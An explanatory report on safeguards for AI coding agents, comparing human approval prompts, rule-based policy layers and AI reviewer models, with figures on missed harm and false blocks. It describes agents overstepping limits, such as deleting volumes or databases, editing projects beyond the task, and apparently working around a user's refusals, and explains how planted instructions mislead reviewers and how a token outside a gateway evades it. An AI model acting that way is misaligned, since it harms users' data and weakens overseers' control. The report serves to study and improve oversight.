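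A better test is to plant a known harmful request and see who refuses it. Anthropic paid for such a test with 1,053 professional testers, who did coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with the text of a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

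These testers had less to lose than most users. The projects weren't theirs, and they knew they were being evaluated, so they may have assumed that nothing on the screen could do real damage. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment of the dangerous prompt at random. If it did not, the fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect the kind of tester who gets through 50 prompts. Anthropic also used the result to argue for replacing the prompts with its own automatic reviewer. In a commentary on the post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the developer Simon Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but wants more independent confirmation of the company's claims about resisting attacks. Even if the tester result were off by a factor of three, more than half of the dangerous commands would still have gone through.

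Weaker evidence from real work points the same way. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents on GitHub, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the first half of reviewers' records to 36.8% in the second half. From the first tenth of reviewing experience to the last, they rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%.

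Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more often but inspect just as closely. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, because a reviewer who reads every line of good code has little to comment on. Approval of changes written by humans fell in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents may have improved, however, and the researchers concede that they did not measure the quality of the agents' code directly. Code review also gives people more time than a permission prompt does, and a project can usually reverse a change it has accepted, whereas an agent may delete a database as soon as someone permits it.

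### Reading one request in four

The cost of inattention is easy to underestimate when the reviewer is good at the job. Imagine a reviewer who reads one request in four and approves the rest unread. When she does read a harmful request, she catches it 90% of the time. If harmful requests are no more likely than others to be among those she reads, the share she stops is

0.25 × 0.90 = 0.225, or 22.5%.

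A reviewer who reads 10 of 40 harmful requests and stops 9 (22.5% of the total) lets 31 through. Training her to catch every harmful request she reads would raise the share she stops only to 25%, while having her read half the requests, with the same catch rate, would raise it to 45%. If settings automatically approve half of the harmful requests before they reach her, the share she stops falls to just over 11%.

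The numbers are invented, and assuming that she reads at random is pessimistic. If she notices deletions and reads 80% of the harmful requests, she stops 72% of them. The share of all prompts that people read therefore matters less than whether they read the dangerous ones, which is why the planted command is more informative than the 97%.

### Knowing enough to judge

A developer who reads a request carefully can still be the wrong person to decide on it. The harness sends approval requests to whoever started the session, and that person may not own the data or understand the system. In the incident with the cancelled job, the job's owner was the best person to ask.

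Agents are often most useful for tasks their users understand least. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 54.2% of developers said they use agents to explore unfamiliar code or technologies, and 51% said they find it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible. A user who needs an agent to write a database command may not be able to tell a safe command from a dangerous one, in which case asking for their approval adds little protection.

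People also seem to overestimate how well they understand their agents. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents did. Almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves to a researcher, described a partial understanding or none. This is only a hint, because the two groups differ in other ways. One participant expressed a common view that only the output and other observable things were clear. Seeing those is enough to judge finished work, but it helps much less in judging a command that hasn't run yet.

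A related experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), had 113 people supervise a simulated day of agent actions. According to a summary by Salerno and colleagues, participants explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the task.

### When something else runs

Approving a command means approving everything it triggers, as with the build command that concealed a malicious script. Even if the developer reads a script first, it may change before it runs. Clicking "always allow" also approves commands that nobody has written yet.

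Approving a whole plan makes this problem worse, although users evidently pay more attention to plans, rejecting 39% of them. If a user approves a plan to "clean up the test databases", the agent still chooses the commands, and the approval doesn't establish that each command fits the plan.

One of Salerno's interviewees approved an action, then watched the agent do something other than what they had expected. The same person, using Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission, refused several requests. After a while the agent stopped asking and carried on working. The interviewee felt that it had found a way around the refusals. It may instead have found a legitimate alternative, which a well-designed agent should look for, but the user couldn't tell which had happened.

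Human approval is not enough on its own partly because a refusal can be ambiguous. A user who refuses to let an agent open a password file may object to opening that file, or to any method that needs the password. With an ordinary prompt, the agent has to guess how far the refusal extends. Salerno and colleagues recommend that products let users say which they mean.

Agents can also go beyond their task while staying within their permissions. One interviewee gave an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another found that an agent with full permission sometimes created extra files and edited the project's introductory document. As in Fedora's bug tracker, every edit was permitted, but the users had approved only where the agent could work and not everything it might do there.

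### What only the user knows

A person is still needed, because the developer may know things that neither a written rule nor an AI reviewer can take into account. She may know that a salesperson is going to show `shop_test_2024` to a customer on Thursday, or that an auditor has asked the company to keep it until the end of the year. She may have promised a colleague an exception to the usual clean-up. Such facts often exist only in someone's head or in an old email.

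Some requests are ambiguous because information is missing, and a more capable model can't supply information it has never received. This is the best of the five arguments Wang and colleagues give for keeping people involved. Similarly, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) credits human oversight with bringing in the user's context, preferences and expertise, and adapting when requirements change.

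They also treat the 21 products they surveyed as large-scale validation of human approval, because all of them kept a person in the security loop and none trusted a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. That evidence weakened four months after the survey ended, when Anthropic announced that an AI reviewer would decide most requests by default in one of the most widely used of those products. Even before that, wide adoption was weak evidence that approval works, because an approval prompt is easy to build and shifts some of the responsibility to the user.

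Anthropic calls the switch from careful manual approval to auto mode "arguably a regression", and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its test with paid testers could not have measured what a careful person adds, because the testers had no customers, colleagues or promises to remember, and the danger of the planted commands was clear from the commands themselves.

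Developers seem to want to be asked when their knowledge matters. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when their instructions were ambiguous.

### The cost of asking less often

If people read few of the approval prompts they get, products could send fewer, but Wang and colleagues argue that this would make the system less secure. They describe a trade-off between security and the burden on the user, and they rate approval of individual actions high on both.

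Each common way of reducing approval prompts has a drawback. "Always allow" widens what the agent may do, and the researchers found any support for narrowing it again in only two of the 21 products. Approving everything for a session widens it faster. A product can instead let actions inside a sandbox run freely and ask only when the agent tries to reach outside. Anthropic reports that this cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, but it protects only what the user has kept out of the sandbox. The researchers prefer asking only about risky actions. They cite a research system called RTBAS, which stopped all the targeted attacks in its tests while losing 2% of its usefulness, but they found no product that had adopted it by April 2026.

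Wang and colleagues placed these designs on their chart by judgement, not measurement, and they overrate approval of individual actions. They credit it with a strong security guarantee because a person must consent to every sensitive action. But the guarantee depends on that person reading the requests, and the burden of handling them stops her from doing so. A harness that sends 200 prompts a day may therefore provide little security while still imposing the full burden.

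For the same reason, showing the reviewer fewer prompts can improve safety. Suppose the harness could remove the three quarters of requests that carry no risk. The reviewer who had time for one request in four could then read all the rest, and would stop 90% of the harmful ones instead of 22.5%. But the harness would have to sort the requests correctly. If it classed a harmful deletion as routine, she would never have the chance to refuse it.

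## How does a rule-based policy layer decide whether an action may run?

A policy layer uses written rules to decide whether an action may run. Before the action runs, an ordinary program compares it with the rules, then allows it, refuses it or escalates it to a person. In the simplest designs, no language model is involved in this check. The same request with the same facts always gets the same answer, and the two-hundredth request of the day gets the same check as the first. But the layer checks only what the rules mention, and a wrong fact leads to a wrong answer.

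### From tool call to decision

The policy layer has to sit where tool calls must pass through it, either in the harness or in a gateway. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for running agents, uses a gateway. This gateway operates outside the agent's own code, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

The layer then identifies the agent and usually the person it works for. It should take both identities from a login token, never from text the model wrote. It also reads the tool's name and the arguments.

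A tool call's arguments seldom contain enough information to decide whether the action may run. A call to delete the volume `vol-7f3` doesn't show what is stored on it, so the layer looks the volume up in a system that keeps such facts, such as the hosting company's inventory. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that treats every tool call as untrusted data and takes a snapshot of the real records before it decides. A note planted in a web page saying that the customer has already agreed has no effect, because LeanGuard accepts only a recorded confirmation of that exact action.

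Once it has the facts, the layer evaluates the rules, returns a decision and logs the request, the facts, the rules that matched and the outcome. Because the rules are deterministic, anyone can replay the log and get the same decisions. Sankar and colleagues replayed the records of their experiments and reproduced all 7,720 decisions. A tired human reviewer couldn't be relied on to repeat every decision. LeanGuard also makes a log entry before the tool runs, so that an operation allowed only once can't run again while the result of the first attempt is unknown.

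### A staging agent asks to delete a production volume

Suppose a company runs two copies of its service: production, which customers use, and a staging environment, where developers try out changes. ("Staging" can also mean holding changes back until someone accepts them, which is a different thing.) A developer called Dana has told an agent to fix a login fault in the staging environment. The agent concludes that a corrupted volume is to blame and asks to delete it. The layer assembles this record:

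```
REQUEST
  agent          repair-agent
  assigned to    staging
  acting for     dana
  tool           delete_volume
  arguments      volume = vol-7f3

FACTS LOOKED UP BY THE LAYER
  vol-7f3.environment    production
  vol-7f3.last_backup    2 hours ago
```

The company has written four rules, and the layer combines them in a fixed order:

```
RULES
  P1  PERMIT    if the tool only reads
  P2  PERMIT    if tool = delete_volume
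                and volume.environment = agent.assigned_to
  F1  FORBID    if tool = delete_volume
                and volume.environment = production
  E1  ESCALATE  if tool = delete_volume
                and volume.last_backup is over 24 hours old

DECISION
  if a fact that a rule needs is missing  -> refuse
  else if any FORBID rule matches         -> refuse
  else if no PERMIT rule matches          -> refuse
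  else if any ESCALATE rule matches       -> ask a person
  else                                    -> allow
```

F1 matches, so the layer blocks the deletion. Even if the company had forgotten to write F1, the layer would still block it, because P2 requires the volume to be in the agent's own environment and no other rule permits the deletion. Production appears to have two protections.

Now suppose that someone created `vol-7f3` by copying the settings of a staging volume and never corrected the label.

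| | Label is "production" | Label is "staging" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| P2, permit | No match | Match |
| F1, forbid | Match | No match |
| E1, escalate | No match | No match |
| Decision | Refuse | Allow |

P2 and F1 both depend on the label, so one wrong label made both protections fail. E1 didn't help because the backup was recent. The program made no error. It refuses when a fact is missing, so a blank label would have been safer than a wrong one.

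Another rule could use a fact from a different source, such as whether any production server has the volume attached. That would catch this mistake but require another lookup. When two environments share one volume, however, a label that has room for only one environment's name can't be correct.

### Who writes the rules

AgentCore's rules are written in Cedar, a language AWS open-sourced in 2023. A Cedar policy has an effect (permit or forbid), a scope (who may do what to which resource) and, if needed, a condition. In one AWS example, a user called "refund-agent" may process refunds only when the amount is below $500. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a condition can refer to the tool's arguments and the caller's login token, among other things. In the volume example, neither contains the environment. Adding an "environment" argument to the tool would be a bad fix, because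 the model would then supply the fact that the rule is supposed to check.

IronCurtain, an open-source project by the security engineer Niels Provos, enforces policies written in plain English. According to Help Net Security's *IronCurtain*, the user writes a "constitution" of principles and guidance, and a language model compiles it into rules for each tool. Another component generates test cases to expose gaps and contradictions, a verifier compares the compiled rules with the original intent, and a judge refines the rules. A separate trusted process then applies them to every tool call. The agent has no credentials and can't edit its own policy or the audit log. Provos calls the project an early research effort, and Help Net Security gives no measurements of how well the compiled rules work.

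AgentCore users can also write policies in plain English, which the service converts to Cedar. In both products, the language model interprets the English before the rules take effect, so a person can read the rules first. This matters because English is imprecise. "Never delete customer data" has to be translated into a list of tools and a test for what counts as customer data, and the translation may omit a log volume that contains customers' addresses. Such an error recurs at every request, but someone can find it by reading the policy file.

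AgentSpec expects the user to write rules in a small language of its own. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give each rule a trigger, a check and a response. In their notation, a rule for the volume might look like this:

```
rule @inspect_volume_deletion
trigger delete_volume
check !in_assigned_environment
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The check is a short function that returns true or false. The possible responses are to stop the agent, ask the user, run a preset action or have the model reconsider.

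The researchers tested AgentSpec on risky coding instructions, with 30 in each of 25 categories, and report that hand-written rules caught over 90% of the unsafe programs. They had written those rules from descriptions of the same risks, so the figure covers only dangers they already knew about. OpenAI's o1 model, after seeing a tenth of the cases, wrote rules that caught 87% of the rest. The hand-written rules also raised false alarms, since the researchers judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless on inspection. The test doesn't show whether the rule for deleting sensitive files works, because the agent declined all 30 instructions to delete them.

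*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) divides its rules into three groups. Task permissions tie the user's original request to the tools and resources it needs. Procedural obligations require a further step, such as the user's approval, when the origin of an argument is doubtful. Hard invariants apply to every task, and one of them blocks any destructive action unless the trusted task includes deletion. Dana asked for a login repair, so this rule would block the deletion of `vol-7f3` without checking the label, provided the system interpreted her request correctly.

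That last condition is necessary because ActGov uses a language model to fill in some of the facts, such as whether an argument came from the user or from an untrusted page. The model must choose from a fixed list of values, and the rules then decide without it. This limits the model's errors but doesn't eliminate them. A model also drafts the rules, which administrators review before use.

### When no rule matches, and when two disagree

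In the volume example, the policy layer refuses any action that no rule permits. Security engineers call this default deny. In AgentCore, an engine with no policies denies everything, according to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*.

| System | If no rule matches | If rules disagree |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCore | Refuses | One forbid overrides every permit |
| IronCurtain | Refuses tools it has no record of | The most restrictive result applies |
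| AgentSpec | Lets the action run | Applies the response of every rule that matches |
| ActGov | Refuses anything outside the task's permissions | Refusals and approval requirements outrank permissions |

Default deny is safer because a forgotten rule blocks legitimate work, and people complain until somebody fixes it. With AgentSpec, a forgotten rule lets an action through, and nobody notices until the action does damage. For example, if the hosting company adds a second tool for deleting volumes, the AgentSpec rule above won't cover it. However, a team can add AgentSpec to an existing agent and start with a single rule, and everything else keeps working.

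Refusing by default can stop an agent from doing most of its ordinary work. Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on two benchmarks in which agents do office-style tasks while planted instructions try to divert them. On one of them, AgentDyn, an agent running DeepSeek-v4-pro completed 76.7% of the ordinary tasks with no guardrail, 60.0% with rules the researchers had developed for that benchmark, and 10.0% with rules developed for the other benchmark. The planted instructions never succeeded in that last test, but an agent that can do only a tenth of its work has little opportunity to be misled. A company whose agents keep getting new kinds of task will probably have to keep writing new permits.

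Rules can conflict when several teams write them. For example, the infrastructure team may permit the repair agent to delete volumes while the security team forbids anyone to delete production volumes. Under Cedar's precedence, the prohibition wins regardless of the order or number of the rules. The security team can therefore add a prohibition without reading everyone else's permits, which is probably the best practical argument for the design. However, a careless prohibition blocks every action it covers, and no permit can make an exception. AWS offers a log-only mode that records what the engine would have decided without blocking anything, so a team can find such mistakes before they disrupt work.

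### Rules about what came before

Cedar evaluates each request without regard to earlier ones. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), AWS found this too narrow for agents because companies want rules that can't be applied using the information in any single request, such as "get approval before acting" or "stop contacting outsiders after reading confidential data".

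Dogwood, which AWS released in August 2026, adds conditions on the agent's history. The main example in AWS's *Temporal policies* lets an agent sell shares only if it received approval for the same stock and number of shares within the past hour. Another AWS example allows a transfer only after a balance check on the same account. A similar rule would solve the problem with the volume's environment by permitting the deletion only if a lookup of the same volume had returned "staging" within the past hour. The environment would then come from the hosting company instead of the model. The rule would still rely on the same label, so a volume wrongly labelled "staging" could still be deleted.

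History rules are easy to get wrong when an agent issues several calls at once. InfoQ describes an AWS example in which transfers may not exceed $5,000 in total, and three transfers of $2,000 arrive before any has finished. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is zero each time, and all three go through. If it adds up requested transfers, the total reaches $6,000 at the third, and the engine blocks it. A limit on how many volumes an agent may delete in an hour has the same problem. LeanGuard logs each call before it runs, which is another way to deal with this.

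The engine also has to keep a trustworthy record of events, and evaluation can slow down as the record grows. In AgentCore, each history condition can look back at most 24 hours, and only within one session. The caller supplies the session identifier, and AWS warns that the count restarts with each new session. A limit of five deletions per session therefore doesn't limit how much an agent can delete in a day.

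### What blocking does to the task

LeanGuard and a second experiment, *Reason Less, Verify More*, used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written company policy. The agent's tools change a simulated database, so researchers can see exactly what the agent did.

Sankar and colleagues ran five small Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks. Without a guardrail, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that took effect, in 28 of 1,390 runs. The true number may well be higher, because the researchers couldn't reconstruct afterwards whether a customer had consented. With the LeanGuard guardrail, no forbidden call ran. This result was guaranteed, because LeanGuard runs only the calls its rules allow, and the same rules define which calls are forbidden.

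| | Tasks completed | Forbidden calls that took effect |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 72.7% | At least 33 |
| LeanGuard, refusal only | 68.9% | 0 |
| LeanGuard, refusal with the reason | 70.9% | 0 |

When LeanGuard only refused an action, task success fell by 3.8 percentage points, more than chance would easily explain. When it also returned the broken rule and a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange", the loss was 1.8 points, which could be chance. The reasons also reduced futile repetition, with blocked calls falling from 983 to 719. A policy layer should give the reason for a refusal, since doing so adds almost no overhead.

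LeanGuard can also look for a permitted version of a refused call, such as a refund to the original payment method instead of a different one. It found one for 88 of the 252 refusals that a change of arguments could have fixed. The researchers ran this search on recorded refusals, so they don't know whether agents or customers would have been satisfied with the substitutes.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found in *Reason Less, Verify More* that blocking some proposed changes raised task success. They wrote four simple checks for the 50 airline tasks, each a short program that reads the database and either allows or rejects a proposed change. The small model GPT-4o mini completed 29.6% of its runs without the checks and 42.0% with them, and a second set of runs with three times as many trials showed nearly the same gain. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but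 the researchers didn't repeat that test and treat the result as suggestive.

The check produces this gain because the airline tools carry out any well-formed request, including a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids, and return no error. Without the check, a forbidden cancellation ruins the task without anyone noticing. When the check rejects the cancellation, the agent gets a message explaining why and can try again. Reddy and colleagues concede that they can't separate the effect of the block from the effect of the message.

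Nearly all of the gain came from the check on whether a reservation was eligible for cancellation, which rejected 161 calls, all correctly. The check on baggage allowances rejected 42 calls, 40 of which were legitimate. The same people wrote both checks from the same policy, and both were deterministic. A deterministic rule can still be consistently wrong, and only an audit like this one reveals the errors.

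The checks also let a call through if they crash, whereas LeanGuard refuses it. Reddy and colleagues chose to let the call through to avoid new false blocks, which is reasonable for a benchmark but would be a poor choice when the call deletes a production volume.

Both experiments used simulated customers and tools with well-structured arguments, so neither measures how well rules prevent the losses described earlier. Shell commands are much harder to assess. In a separate test that included file-system tasks, LeanGuard could not determine what general shell commands would do, so it refused all 2,728 of them. Success on ordinary file-system tasks fell from 22.2% to 3.0%, though the agents in that test also lacked write permission.

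### What a proof covers

LeanGuard takes its name from Lean, a language for writing both programs and mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Its central theorem concerns the decision rule. For a proposed call *c*,

allow(*c*) ⇔ (at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid holds) ∧ (no check ended in an error)

where ∧ means "and", and ⇔ means that each side is true exactly when the other is. A requirement is an obligation that must hold in addition to the permit, such as the customer's confirmation. Sankar and colleagues proved that whenever LeanGuard allows a call, the call satisfies the right-hand side as an independent definition of the policy language interprets it, for every policy and every history. This rules out a whole class of programming errors, such as a mishandled time window that lets an expired approval count.

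The theorem doesn't rule out a bad policy. Sankar and colleagues wrote two rules that were stricter than the company policy in the benchmark, and those two rules alone accounted for 164 of the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped. The theorem held for all 164. Among the LeanGuard runs that returned reasons, an AI judge flagged 88 for violating the company's policy, although LeanGuard had allowed every call in them. Some of the flags were the judge's mistakes, but others were for provisions missing from the Lean rules, such as a limit on the total extra data a customer could buy. In a few runs, the customer's recorded confirmation was wrong because another model had generated it from the conversation.

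A proof can also concern the rules themselves. Before deployment, ActGov uses Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, to look for a counterexample to each safety property that its designers have stated:

∃ *r*, *v* : Domain(*r*) ∧ Policy(*r*, *v*) ∧ ¬Assertion(*r*, *v*)

Z3 checks whether there is a possible record *r* for which the policy gives a verdict *v* that breaks the stated property. If Z3 proves that there is none, the policy has that property for every record ActGov can represent. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents similar tools for checking Cedar policies. Those tools can't analyze conditions on an agent's history, and InfoQ gives this as the reason AWS made Dogwood a separate language.

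In the volume example, such a tool could prove that the four rules never allow anyone to delete a volume whose environment is labelled "production". The mislabelled volume would still be deleted, even though the proof is correct. Sankar and colleagues say the guarantee holds if the observed facts match reality and every consequential call passes through the monitor. A buyer told that a guardrail is "formally verified" should ask which property the vendor proved and who checks the labels.

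### Is this ordinary access control?

This approach is arguably not new. Accounts have had permissions for decades, and Cedar was released as a general access-control language. AWS's *Introducing Cedar, an open-source language for access control* (2023) lists the familiar access models Cedar supports, based on a user's role or attributes, and does not present it as a tool for agents.

The objection describes the mechanism correctly, and it is also a good guide to what to do first. A credential that works only in the staging environment protects production volumes regardless of the gateway's rules. This protection can still depend on someone having put the volume in the right environment, but fewer parts can fail.

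Reddy and colleagues have some evidence for the administrator's side. In the retail part of τ²-bench, the tools already refuse many forbidden changes. Adding checks there lowered success on eight tasks from 62.5% to 57.8%. The difference could be chance, and the researchers attribute much of it to a bug in their own check. They conclude that rules a tool can enforce belong in the tool. LeanGuard's results fit this. With reasons given, success fell by 7.9 points on the retail tasks but rose slightly on the airline and telecom tasks.

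Ordinary permissions belong to an account and stay the same from one task to the next, while an agent's tasks change. If Dana asks the agent to delete old staging volumes on Monday and to fix a login fault on Tuesday, the account can still delete volumes on Tuesday unless someone removes that right. A rule like ActGov's can refuse a deletion on Tuesday because nobody asked for one. A history rule can require an approval for that specific volume within the past hour, and an argument rule can limit refunds to $500. Databases can also enforce some of these rules through constraints and stored procedures, but the company can't add a stored procedure to a service that someone else runs.

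PocketOS was in this position with Railway's tokens. A gateway could have supplied the missing limit by holding the token itself and permitting only the calls that manage web domains. But AWS says that enforcement in AgentCore applies to tool traffic "routed through the Gateway", so with a copy of the token still in a file, the agent could have called Railway directly.

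## Can another AI model judge the action, and does it matter who supplies it?

A model-based reviewer is a second AI model that reads a proposed action, usually with part of the surrounding session, and judges whether the action should run. The harness enforces that judgment. A reviewer can help with questions a written rule can't settle, such as whether "remove the old test database" covers `shop_test_2024`. The answer depends on what the developer meant, and language models are fairly good at interpreting sentences.

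### What the reviewer reads

In Claude Code's auto mode, the best-documented example, most actions never reach the AI reviewer. Anthropic says that read-only tools and edits inside the project folder run without review, as do actions allowed by the user's narrow rules. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command. The reviewer checks all other actions, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

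The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness strips out the agent's own prose, because an agent could write a persuasive excuse for a bad action. It also strips out everything the tools returned, because attackers can plant instructions there. In the developer's case, the reviewer would receive her sentence and the call to delete `shop_test_2024`, but not the list of three databases that the server returned, so it couldn't check whether the agent took the name from that list or made it up. Anthropic accepts this loss in return for resistance to planted instructions.

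Along with the transcript, the reviewer receives a fixed set of instructions to judge an action's real effect instead of its wording, and to treat whatever the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Customers can edit the parts that set which systems to trust, what to block and which exceptions to allow. The default has more than twenty block rules, covering actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage and switching off logs.

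The reviewer first answers, with a single yes or no, whether to block the action. If the answer is no, the action runs. If it is yes, the reviewer reads the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides. A second yes stops the action, and the harness returns the reason to the agent, which can then try something safer.

### Trading missed harm for false blocks

A check can miss a harmful action by allowing it, or make a false block by refusing a legitimate one. Suppose a reviewer estimates the probability *p* that an action is harmful, and the harness blocks the action when *p* reaches a threshold *t*. Lowering *t* catches more harmful actions but also causes more false blocks.

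The best threshold depends on what each error costs. If a missed harmful action costs *M* and a false block costs *B*, blocking is worthwhile when *p* × *M* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *B*, which gives

*t* = *B* / (*B* + *M*).

If losing a database is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary interruption, the harness should block an action once the probability of harm reaches 1%. This assumes the probabilities are accurate, and a model's estimates often aren't.

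Auto mode's two stages act like two settings of such a threshold. Anthropic tested them on three sets of actions:

| | False blocks among 10,000 real tool calls | Misses among 52 real overeager actions | Misses among 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one that serves the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised, as at PocketOS.

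Suppose 10 out of 10,000 actions are harmful. At these rates, the first stage alone would block about 849 legitimate actions and miss 0.7 harmful ones on average. Both stages together would block 40 and miss 1.7. The second stage therefore prevents about 809 false blocks but lets through one more harmful action. That trade-off is good if the extra action overwrites a scratch file but terrible if it deletes `shop`, so a single threshold for both is hard to defend.

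The 17% rests on about nine misses, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The cases also come from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, which leaves out harm that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but accepted consent that didn't cover the action. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite shared history.

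### 720 interruptions and seven rejections

OpenAI's Codex runs commands freely inside a sandbox but has to ask when a command needs to reach outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a separate Codex agent, Auto-review, answers those requests in the user's place. It weighs the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. At the time, it ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting.

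Trębacz and her co-authors, who work at OpenAI, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from the company's own use. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and rejected seven. Codex continued by a safer route after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so there were three interruptions instead of 720.

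This is much more convenient, but the seven rejections don't measure accuracy, because the snapshot doesn't include how many of the 720 actions were harmful. People's 97% approval rate doesn't measure accuracy either. The reviewer could have been right all seven times, or it could have blocked seven harmless actions and approved harmful ones among the other 713. OpenAI's 99.1% approval rate has a similar weakness because the company measured it on real requests that users had approved. A reviewer that approved everything would have scored 100%.

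OpenAI measured misses mostly on synthetic cases because its own traffic contains few dangerous actions. Auto-review refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions that followed an attacker's planted instructions. It scored 96.1% on the hard version of MonitoringBench, though that test counts a single rejection anywhere in a session as success.

The 99.3% covers running an attacker's code, leaking secrets and uploading data. The most relevant figure for data loss is the 90.2% that Trębacz and colleagues report in a footnote, which covers all their attack categories, including destructive deletions and data tampering. The categories left out of the 99.3% must have scored below 90.2% on average. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review mostly allowed the missed cases because it judged the harm not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. If those judgments were right,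 some of the misses are faults in the test.

OpenAI warns against treating Auto-review as a security guarantee. Its testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and the reviewer does not check actions inside the sandbox, including the deletion of a project file. The home-directory deletions of July 2026 are weak evidence of how well Auto-review works, because they most commonly happened when it was off.

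### Why one product can miss 11% or 81%

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report what they call the first independent evaluation of auto mode. Their test, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts in which the user's intent is clear but the exact target, the extent of possible damage or the level of risk is not. The tasks are cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and clearing out build files.

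besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the test, gives the results for 253 actions. Claude Opus had labelled each one, and people had checked the labels.

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Action went beyond what the user authorised | 27 | 115 |
| Action was authorised | 22 | 89 |

Auto mode missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81.0%) and falsely blocked 22 of 111 authorised ones (19.8%). The reviewer received 160 of these actions, and it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and falsely blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. Those rates imply that the reviewer missed 64 unauthorised actions. The other 51 never reached it, so a better reviewer model would not have caught them. They were most likely edits inside the project folder.

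The 81% figure and Anthropic's 17% can both be correct. As besthub.dev points out, AmPermBench deliberately puts authorised and unauthorised targets next to each other, while Anthropic's cases come from ordinary work.

Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 obviously dangerous commands that Anthropic planted for its paid testers, or 89%, which is a miss rate of 11%. In other tests its miss rate was 17% and 81%, so anyone who quotes a miss rate for auto mode has to say which test it comes from.

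The product has also changed since Ji and colleagues tested it in the spring. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked the reviewer with synthetic cases, Anthropic gave it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the updated reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

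People sometimes catch overreach at least as well as a model does. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* compared three ways of supervising an agent's simulated day. Approving each action by hand blocked 20.1 percentage points more overreach than rules the participants had written themselves, and automated review by a model blocked 14.5 points more than those rules. Subtracting one figure from the other puts manual approval about 6 points ahead of automated review, a gap small enough to be chance. However, participants faced only 18 prompts, while a developer may face hundreds.

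### A gate that combines code and probability

A reviewer works better when it doesn't have to establish every fact itself. *Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, a gate that divides the work between ordinary programs and a model. Before deployment, a language model turns a company's policy into yes/no questions and short programs. When an agent proposes to cancel an airline booking, a program can work out from the records how long ago the customer booked, and a small model called Kev judges whether the customer asked to cancel or only asked about cancelling.

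Kev is a "decision model", which returns a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text. JevAct counts an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less. JevAct flags a tool call if a program finds a violation or if Kev's answers break the rule for that tool. The agent then gets feedback and may revise the call.

The 5% threshold is lenient. If Kev assigned only a 10% probability to the customer having asked for the cancellation, the answer would still count as "yes". JevAct also allows two revisions and then carries out the agent's next proposal without checking it, which keeps a customer-service agent from getting stuck. For a deletion, the last step should instead be a refusal or an escalation.

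With GPT-4.1 as the agent, a single trial on about 50 airline tasks gave these results:

| Gate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Every change sent back once, without checking | 50.0% |
| Kev's questions only | 57.1% |
| Programs only | 68.0% |
| Programs and Kev | 72.0% |

The programs account for most of the gain. Adding Kev to them led to about two more completed tasks, which could be due to chance. With another agent model, gpt-oss-120b, sending every change back for reconsideration helped as much as the full gate. The test measures completed tasks, so it doesn't show how often the gate misses harm.

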